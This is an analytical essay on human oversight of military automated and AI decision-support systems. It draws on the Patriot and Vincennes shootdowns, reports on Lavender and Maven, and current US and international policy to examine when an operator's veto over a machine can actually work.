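Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence system, appeared to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the army came to rely on it. That experience was out of date by the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when many friendly aircraft were flying. Patriot batteries shot down two of them and killed three airmen.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot is a decision-support system that identifies and ranks threats, and a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it is an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop, because it fires unless a person stops it.

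### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first shootdown. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

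The symbol was wrong because Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria covering types from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft did not respond to the query because its transponder had failed, probably after losing power without triggering a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

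British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not taught them to recognise false alarms. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

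After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to check targets before it fired again. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the 1970s, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars*. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare to fire. Because the software was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

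According to Hawley, the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do. Either way, the director was wrong about what the system would do next, and someone can make that mistake while knowing exactly how often it misidentifies aircraft. The standby arrangement nominally gave people more control, but it also meant that an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

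### What the army had taught its crews

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. It considered this suitable for heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms and nine real ones.

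*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports 11 engagements by American crews in all. Ten were against objects that the system had classified as ballistic missiles, and nine of those objects were in fact ballistic missiles. The only engagement against an object classified as an anti-radiation missile killed the Tornado's crew. A crew that understood Patriot well might therefore have trusted the ballistic missile label much more than the anti-radiation missile label. One engagement is too few to be sure, and these figures leave out every alarm on which a crew held fire.

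Prewar tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley reports that engineers did not fully fix the problem and that crews did not learn about it in training. The army also put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and trained them with rote drills. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

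Michael Vane, the general who asked Hawley to study the shootdowns, complained of the crews' "absolute trust in automation". He also asked how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". More accurate beliefs about the software would solve only part of that problem, because a soldier who knows its faults can still lose concentration.

There is strong evidence that the army taught crews to trust the system. The British inquiry, the Defense Science Board and Hawley all say so, although they drew on some of the same investigations. Hawley had warned the army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has an interest in showing that he was right. The published accounts give much less evidence of what the people at the consoles thought, and the full American reports are classified.

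Hawley warns against blaming the operators, who did what the army had trained them to do. The belief of the crew that shot down the Tornado seems to have been wrong, but it was official doctrine, and they had few ways to check it in the minute they had. A sceptical crew could have waited, which would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the symbol had been right, waiting could have got the crew killed.

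After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the order effectively took Patriot out of use. After two errors, the military had gone from trusting the system too much to hardly using it. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles.

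The army later began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events didn't follow the script.

### USS Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying about 290 people, over the Persian Gulf. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Aegis can fire by itself in one of its modes, but that day it served as decision support, and the captain, William Rogers, turned the firing key.

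Aegis recorded what its radar detected and what many of the operators did at their consoles. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares these recordings with the crew's reports and testimony:

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder signal | Mode III, which airliners use | Mode II as well, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
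| Altitude at launch | About 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the airway, three to four miles from its centre | Not on the line that airliners normally followed |

The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 probably came from a real signal. An operator had pointed a transponder reader at the area around Bandar Abbas airport, which served both airliners and military aircraft. The operator had to adjust the reader's range by hand, so it did not follow the Airbus as it flew away. The reader probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced an F-14.

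The false reports that the aircraft was descending are harder to explain, because the sailor who made most of them had a display that should have shown it climbing. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, accepted a medical team's suggestion of "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress expects an attack and misperceives information that doesn't fit.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, gives another explanation. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reassigned the old number to an American jet descending far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got an accurate answer about the jet instead of the airliner. The recordings give this some support, as they show that one operator briefly called up track 4474 when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported for the Airbus.

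The officer advising Rogers on air defence did not check the reports that the aircraft was descending before passing them on. His own console would have shown that it was climbing, but he testified that he trusted the people reporting to him. Rogers was watching the large screens, which could not show altitude.

### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. The West Point paper by Kahn and colleagues repeats this and uses the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion.

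The official investigation contradicts them. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People had to make that judgment. On the Vincennes, one operator labelled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" soon after take-off, and another later tagged it as an F-14 on a large screen.

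Aegis had data suggesting that the aircraft was an airliner, particularly its steady climb. The Mode III signal was weaker evidence because Iranian military aircraft used that mode too. The investigating admiral thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. So the crew could have avoided the disaster by using that data better, but they did not overrule the system, because it had not identified the aircraft. They misread or overlooked some of its data, gave too much weight to a stray transponder signal, and believed one another.

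The clearest mistaken belief about Aegis was that of David Carlson, who captained another ship, the frigate USS Sides. He judged that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave it a better picture than his own. He might have warned the Vincennes if he had not put too much trust in a system he wasn't using.

Rogers's orders and the lack of time also affected his decision. After an Iraqi jet hit USS Stark in 1987, new rules stressed that American captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around 4 July. Rogers made his decision less than four minutes after he learned of the aircraft, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Cox writes that some naval officers thought Rogers had put himself in this position by being too aggressive. He had taken the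 ship into Iranian waters to pursue the boats.

Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crowe thought that the crew would still have treated the aircraft as hostile without the F-14 label, and that the reported descent was unlikely to have been decisive. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been decisive. If Crowe was right, correcting the crew's beliefs about the aircraft's type and altitude would not have been enough to keep Rogers from firing. He would also have needed positive evidence that the aircraft was harmless, or a rule that let him wait longer.

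### Different doctrine for similar machines

Kahn and colleagues compare the army's Patriot and the navy's Aegis because the two can automate much the same tasks. They report that army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. The navy had several trained sailors help identify each aircraft, and one of its manuals warned that the equipment could fail. They conclude that an organisation's doctrine and training can affect how much its people rely on a machine.

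The accidents are consistent with this, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a symbol, while the officers on the Vincennes acted mainly on what their colleagues told them. But a few accidents in two services, 15 years apart, are weak evidence that doctrine caused the difference. The navy manual dates from 1991, so it doesn't show what the crew of the Vincennes had learned by 1988, and its warning may be a response to the shootdown.

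The manual also shows that people who distrust a machine may still fire. Under its instructions, sailors who had little time and could not get the correct reply from an aircraft were to assume that the aircraft was an enemy. A sailor who followed that advice at the Patriot console would have treated the silent Tornado as hostile, even if he distrusted the equipment.

*Machine Failing* (2024) instead argues that both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns happened because the military developed and bought the systems badly. Evidence for this includes the unfixed misclassifications, the transponder reader that operators had to adjust by hand, and the large screens that didn't show altitude. Bad design and mistaken beliefs can also combine, as when designers leave a fault in a machine and trainers who don't know about it teach the crew to trust the machine.

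The accident reports also say little about the nine real missiles, at which Patriot crews presumably fired with the same trust in the system.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The Vincennes investigators could check people's memories against the recordings. One sailor remembered the Airbus at 7,800 feet, a figure he said he hadn't "been able to get out of" his mind, but it was more than 5,000 feet higher. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists errors in the first official account, including Crowe's early statements that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. For current wars, the public has similar early accounts and memories but no recordings to check them against.

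Lavender is Israeli decision-support software that marks people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the target was a man. They did this even though they knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli military, by contrast, says that its software only helps analysts, who must examine each target independently, and that a commander makes the final decision to attack.

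Later reporting put more emphasis on commanders. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, write in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept, but they say the controversies are beyond the scope of their paper.

If the officers' account is accurate, they knew that one in ten of the software's targets was wrong, so overconfidence in the software does not explain what they did, and reminding them of the error rate would have changed nothing. They could still have been wrong about their own check, for example by thinking that 20 seconds was enough to catch the worst errors.

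Lack of time may explain the 20-second checks, depending on how many names each officer receives. An officer who receives 50 names a day and spends 20 seconds on each finishes in 17 minutes. He has time to look harder, so either his orders don't require it or he sees no point in it. If he receives 1,400 names, checking each for 20 seconds nearly fills an eight-hour shift. The military could settle this by publishing how many names each officer handled.

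A commander who lowers the threshold can also leave analysts with less time for each name. Suppose the software gives 1,000 people a score above 90% and identifies 95% of them correctly. It gives another 2,000 people a score between 70% and 90%, and identifies 80% of them correctly. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 70% increases the list from 1,000 names to 3,000, and the number of wrong names from 50 to 450. The same analysts then have a third of the time for each name, even though their beliefs about the software haven't changed and may be accurate.

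There are reasons to doubt both accounts. Officers who talk to a journalist about something that troubles them may not be typical of their unit. The military has strong legal and political reasons to describe its procedures rather than what officers do on a busy night. Both accounts could be true if the rules require an independent examination and some officers spent only 20 seconds on it.

### How the Gaza reports and the Israeli experiment could both be right

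In the Israeli experiment, military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from AI than when it came from people. This seems to conflict with reports that officers in the same armed forces approved an AI system's targets almost automatically.

But the participants in the experiment were free to say no. An officer in Gaza may have had the same doubts but approved the target out of obedience rather than trust, because a commander had already decided that Lavender's list was good enough. Participants were also most reluctant to rely on AI when many civilians would die. If commanders decide in advance how many civilian deaths are acceptable, an officer's own reluctance has less influence on the decision.

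The experiment also compared AI with human sources, which the reports about Lavender do not. Officers who spent 20 seconds checking each of Lavender's targets might have spent only ten on a target from a trusted colleague. In that case, they were warier of the machine but still checked far too little.

A long queue of real targets may also have made officers less cautious than participants were with hypothetical ones. Records would show whether this happened if they included how long each officer spent on targets from Lavender and on targets from human analysts, and how many of each he rejected.

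### American strikes in Iran and Iraq

In the 2026 war against Iran, senior American commanders using the Maven Smart System, another decision-support system, reportedly got information in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. Kahn and colleagues, relying on press reports, write that this helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

In the opinion article *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan writes that about 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds. But many teams can work at once, and planners can study targets for months before a war, so the average doesn't show how long anyone considered a particular strike.

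An American strike hit a girls' school in southern Iran and killed at least 157 people, most of them students. Marijan writes that later reporting pointed to outdated intelligence, though many people had suspected that AI chose the target. If so, an officer's trust in AI may have had little to do with the strike. An officer who distrusted the software and checked its output against the same outdated intelligence would have found that they matched. To catch the error, the officer would have needed newer information, or at least the date of the old information and enough time to question it.

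The number of strikes could matter even if each officer was as careful as before. Suppose one target file in 200 is dangerously out of date. A force that strikes ten targets has about a 95% chance of using none of these files, while a force that strikes 1,000 should expect to use about five. Faster software can therefore lead to more civilian deaths even if nobody trusts it too much. It is not known whether this happened in Iran.

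Marijan also describes the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in an American strike in Iraq in 2024. A joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, identified him as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. The acknowledgement establishes that the military used AI at some stage, but not that the software made a mistake or that an officer wrongly believed it.

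### Autonomous guidance in Ukraine

Jamming in Ukraine often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses a target on the video feed and software steers the drone towards it, even after the link fails. This is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, because a person selected the target, but a drone that looks for a new target after losing the first one would be.

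According to an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, such capabilities are emerging in Ukraine, Israel and several Western armed forces, and a drone that finds a target cannot always wait for approval from headquarters. The article includes no testimony from drone pilots. Public evidence is too limited to establish what Ukrainian operators believe their guidance software can do or when they choose not to use it.

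How often pilots use the software would be weak evidence of how much they trust it. A pilot who thinks it loses its target half the time should still switch it on when jamming starts, because without it the drone will almost certainly miss. His choices when the link to the drone is good would be more informative. If he lets the software finish the attack when he could steer the drone himself, he probably thinks it is at least as accurate as he is, or he is busy with something else. If he switches it off near his own troops, he may doubt that it can stay on the right target. Videos of successful strikes cannot show these choices, since they usually leave out both the misses and the times the pilot decided not to rely on the software.

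## Rules on human control, tested against the evidence

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have satisfied a rule requiring a human in the loop, since a person at the console decided to fire. To prevent that accident, a rule would also have had to cover what the crew knew about the software, what else they could see and how long they had to look. Governments have written rules that cover some of this, but none is a treaty.

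### American policy

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The latest published text, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and training on what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The policy therefore relies on training to give operators an accurate mental model of the weapon.

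According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition. On one reading, a commander who studies the airspace and then switches on an air-defence gun has exercised appropriate judgment, even if nobody can stop the individual shots.

Officials don't always describe the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons accurately. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. The official may have meant only that somebody decides to launch the weapon.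 Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

According to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before the military develops or deploys it, unless it meets specific exemptions. One exemption covers human-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or vehicles against sudden attack. Patriot does a similar job in automatic mode, so a new system much like it could avoid the extra review, even though the army taught Patriot crews to trust the system too much.

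The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no new version had appeared publicly by early December. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment. Less testing would weaken human control even if the wording on judgment stayed the same, because the army would know less about the weapon's faults and could teach its operators less.

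Congress may write some of the policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and define part of what that means. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind the selection of targets. The Pentagon would have to set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill relies on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver under the directive within 30 days and give its reasons, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

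Most of the evidence about soldiers and AI concerns decision support, which the directive does not clearly cover because software that only recommends targets is not a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system. If the Pentagon did, the directive's requirements on training and testing could apply to a program like Maven.

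### International texts and allied policy

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy comes closest to a rule about operators' beliefs. It asks states to train the people who use military AI, or who approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" of the systems and can reduce the risk of automation bias. It applies to decision support as well as to weapons. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, as Kahn and colleagues report, but it is not legally binding. The training clause doesn't mention algorithm aversion, so an army could follow it by teaching soldiers to doubt every recommendation, which would leave them trusting the systems too little.

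Kahn and colleagues also quote a May 2025 draft by the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons. It would have states take measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", which depends on states knowing how to do this. The draft has no legal force. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In September 2026 the group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls heavily watered down.

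The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. According to Løvold, who favours a treaty, Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Early on the last morning, the other states replaced it with "elaborate" and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its legal status open. The consensus requirement lets any one of them block a binding rule.

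Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", according to a defence ministry publication of November 2024, and its wider doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO asks for appropriate levels of judgment and care and for clear human responsibility. These phrases appear in an essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website. The essay's title implies that Australia has yet to choose its own standard. Australia told the UN group in 2019 that it relies on a series of controls throughout a weapon's life, including legal review, testing, training and rules of engagement. Britain and Australia have both endorsed the Political Declaration.

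The choice between "judgment", "oversight" and "control" matters to diplomats because a commander can exercise judgment before launch and have no control afterward. But a gunner cannot learn from any of these terms how well he has to know the software, or how many targets he can properly check in an hour.

### Four conditions for an effective veto

A person's veto over a machine can work only if the person knows when the machine fails, has evidence from another source and time to examine it, and is free to refuse.

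| Condition | What the studies show | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knows when the system fails | Patriot crews did not learn about misclassifications that the army's own tests had found, and soldiers are unlikely to discover rare faults by using a weapon | Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration require or urge training on limits |
| The operator can see independent evidence | People in the simulated drone mission, who could not look at the target again, reversed most of the identifications that the robot disputed | The Senate draft requires adequate monitoring data, which could all come from the system itself |
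| The operator has time | Military aviators accepted more of the automation's prompts when their workload was high | None sets a minimum time or a maximum workload |
| The operator is free to refuse | Israeli personnel in an experiment approved fewer targets from AI than from people, but officers in Gaza reportedly approved Lavender's targets after about 20 seconds | None protects an operator who refuses because he doubts the machine |

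Soldiers already have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. That duty doesn't help an analyst who thinks a target is 60% likely to be wrong, because an order to approve it may not be clearly unlawful.

The veto can fail if any one condition fails. Suppose each condition holds for 80% of the software's mistakes, independently of the others. All four will then hold for only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, of mistakes. Even if the army trains its operators so well that they always know when the system might fail, the figure rises only to 51%, which is a reason to doubt any policy that relies on training alone.

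An army could test each condition separately:

- **Knowledge of failures.** Show the operator 100 images and ask which ones the software will mislabel, then compare the answers with what it does.
- **Independent evidence.** Hide the software's output and see whether the operator can still identify targets better than chance. If he can't, he has nothing to check the software against.
- **Time.** Measure how long he needs to reach his usual accuracy, and compare that with the time he gets in a realistic exercise.
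- **Freedom to refuse.** Compare how often operators veto the same recommendations when their commander can see their choices and when he can't.

Independent evidence is the hardest kind to supply for an autonomous weapon, because a second camera adds expense and weight, and jamming can cut the video link. The supervisor may then have to judge the weapon from its own reports. If the weapon operates out of contact, the commander can veto an attack only by not launching. The commander has to make that decision using evidence about the place rather than the target, such as whether civilian trucks use the road at night, and predict how the weapon will behave there.

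### What the remedies can do

Training works best when it teaches soldiers about particular faults. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is much less useful. A gunner could watch clips in which the software mistook a long camera lens for a rifle, and learn that this happens mostly in poor light. Some evidence supports this approach, since telling people about an automated car's limits beforehand prevented a fall in trust after a malfunction.

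The incident repository in the Senate draft could supply the clips, but only if they reach the operators at the consoles. The Patriot test results did not reach them. The repository would also miss some of the most important errors, because someone has to notice a near miss to report it. If the software failed to flag an armed man and he then walked away, the repository would have no record of it.

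Showing test results and confidence scores should help people who have never seen the system fail. The American officers' trust rose with a system's stated precision, and soldiers questioned about autonomous weapons asked to see success and failure rates. But the figures have to match the conditions, because a single average would mislead a gunner whose software is much worse at dusk than at noon.

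A rule could require the display to show separate figures for each condition in which the army has tested the system, and a clear notice when the army has not tested it in current conditions. That notice may be the most valuable part of the display, but program offices would dislike it because it would show how much testing they had skipped.

Explanations are a less certain remedy. They reduced aversion to AI in the Israeli experiment, but that doesn't mean they improve checking. An army could test this by giving explanations to half of its operators and comparing how many wrong recommendations each half stops. Until it has done that, it shouldn't count an explanation feature as evidence of human control.

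Another idea is to record the operator's own judgment before he sees the machine's advice. Both the West Point task and the simulated drone mission used this order, and the drone participants still changed most of the answers the robot disputed. Neither study tested the opposite order, so they don't show how much answering first protected against deference to the machine.

The record may be more useful than its effect on the operator. Suppose an analyst disagrees with the software 40 times in a month and defers to it 30 times. If later intelligence settles 20 of those 30 cases, and the analyst's first judgment was right in 12 of those 20, his unit has some reason to think he defers too easily. If a strike goes wrong, the record also shows whether he objected. But the method takes extra time, and it can't be used for each shot by an autonomous weapon that attacks before its supervisor has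 formed a judgment.

The most direct remedy is to measure, before fielding a weapon, how many of its errors operators catch. The Senate draft would have testers check that weapons function as anticipated in realistic environments, but a weapon can pass that test even if its operator catches none of its errors.

Measuring how often operators catch the software's errors takes many trials. If they catch 30 of 50 errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. Software that errs once in 200 labels would make 50 errors in about 10,000 labels, so testers would have to add errors, preferably copies of the software's past mistakes. If one label in 50 is wrong, ten operators who each check 50 labels a day will see a total of 50 errors in five days. That is enough to judge the group, but each operator will see only about five errors, too few to judge anyone individually.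 Errors will also be four times as common as in service, which may make operators more alert, so the test probably gives an upper limit on the share they will catch in the field.

Testers must also count wrongful vetoes. Engineers can't determine by testing how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed target, so a minister or senior commander should have to set a figure and publish the reasoning.

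### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies, mostly about civilian government, and concluded that people are generally unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. The requirement still lets officials promise that a human will check an algorithm, which gives them a reason to adopt one they should have rejected.

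In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish objects to the way operators of automated systems take the blame for failures over which they had little control. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology and the people who built it.

The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS gave some support to this worry by placing responsibility for the lawful use of AI with "the human operator and the chain of command", which leaves out whoever designed, tested and bought the software. But operators don't always take the blame. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado had followed their procedures. In such a case the greater danger may be that nobody is responsible.

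One reply to Green is that operators do catch some errors, which an army would miss if it removed them. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 strikes, 100 of them wrong, and an army fields it only because it expects operators to stop 60 of the wrong ones. In practice they stop ten, and 90 go ahead. Removing the operators would make things worse, as defenders of oversight say, because those ten strikes would go ahead too. But Green is also right, because without the promise of oversight the army would not have fielded the system, and none of the 90 would have happened.

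They are comparing the same operators with different alternatives. Whether Green's alternative is better also depends on what the army would use instead. If the army attacked the same targets with artillery and old maps, it might kill more people than it does with the software.

Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. Applied to weapons, this rule would let an army keep the operator's veto but not assume that operators will catch errors unless someone has shown that they can. In the example, the army would have to decide whether to field the system assuming 90 wrongful strikes instead of 40. A more cautious army could require the system to be acceptable without an operator and treat any operator's catches as an additional safeguard. That standard would suit weapons that may lose contact with their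 supervisors.

A fair rule on blame would depend on the same conditions as the veto. If a commander gives an analyst 20 seconds for each target and no evidence beyond the software's score, the commander should answer for the errors that the analyst could not have caught. The analyst should answer for the error if he had ten minutes and a clear picture of a man with a camera. The records of target selection in the Senate draft would help tell these cases apart only if they also included what was on the operator's screen and for how long.

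### Meaningful human command

Some researchers think trying to preserve human control over each attack is a mistake. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They say people's role will move from control to command as machines become more autonomous.

Their model is mission command, which has roots in the Prussian army and which many Western forces profess to follow. The commander states the purpose of the operation and the result she wants, and sets limits and an acceptable level of risk. Subordinates then decide how to achieve that result. For example, a commander might tell six armed drones to stop enemy armour from crossing a bridge before dawn, to stay at least 300 metres from a hospital, and to return if they lose contact with one another. She would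 not approve individual attacks.

This is closer to how people use autonomous weapons than the idea of a gunner with a veto, because the most important human decisions come before launch. Nobody would have to pretend that someone can check hundreds of targets an hour, either. But the criticism of meaningful human control is partly unfair. If that standard means effective control over the outcome, a commander could meet it by choosing the place, time and targets carefully, without approving each shot.

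The larger problem is that command depends even more than supervision on accurate beliefs about the machine. Suppose the drones mistake one civilian truck in 50 for an armoured vehicle, and 200 civilian trucks use the road that night. If the commander believes the drones never make this mistake, they will attack about four trucks before she learns otherwise. A supervisor with the same belief would at least have a chance to see each truck before it was attacked.

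Mission command also works because subordinates understand things the commander left out. A lieutenant at the bridge would radio for advice if a column of refugees appeared, but the drones may not. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, makes trust depend on competence in the assigned task. They answer "Yes and No" to the question of whether machines can meet a number of the principles of mission command. Their proposal will be much safer if armies apply that doctrine literally and test machines task by task. A commander could also take a test in which she predicts what the drones will do in 50 simulated situations. She would not be allowed to command them until her predictions were good enough.

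### Handlers instead of users

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests a different model, in which soldiers at first treat opaque autonomous systems as they treat working dogs, and the people who use them see themselves as handlers. A handler can't read a dog's mind, but learns by training with it what it does well and what distracts it, and remains responsible for what it does. Wood thinks this would make responsibility for a machine's actions easier to trace.

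Drawing on work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, he also separates trust in performance (whether a system is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical), which the surveys mostly combined. One weapon might find and hit enemy vehicles every time but take no account of the civilians beside them, while another might hit less reliably because its designers made it hold back near civilians. A handler who knew only their hit rates would choose the first, even for a peacekeeping mission. So an operator who "knows when the system fails" must also know which factors it was not designed to take into account.

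Pairing each handler with one system, as the military does with dogs, would give him far more experience with it than a short course would. This would help most with frequent faults. He would soon learn that the camera fogs up on cold mornings, but if the software mislabels one person in 200, he could watch it label 100 people and probably see no mistakes. He may also fail to recognize the mistakes he does see, because software can display a wrong label exactly as it displays a right one, whereas an uncertain dog may hesitate.

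The comparison with dogs hides an advantage of machines. One dog's mistakes reveal little about another dog, but robots with the same software have the same faults. If 500 handlers each see 100 labels, and one label in 200 is wrong, together they will see about 250 mistakes, enough to learn which objects the software confuses. They would have to report those mistakes to one another, though, and a system built around the bond between one handler and one machine might discourage that.

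Wood acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect and offers it as a starting point. He hopes that people will eventually see these systems as genuine collaborators. That goal is risky because the weapons may not infer unstated limits. The American soldiers who rejected the idea of autonomous weapons as "battle buddies" may have had the safer attitude.

Software updates are another difficulty, because an engineer can replace a robot's targeting software overnight, while a dog changes slowly. After an update, the handler's two years of experience may mislead him. The army could freeze the software and accept its known faults, or retest the handler and the robot together after every update. The Pentagon programme that flew AI in dogfights sometimes revised its software within a day, which would leave no time for retesting.
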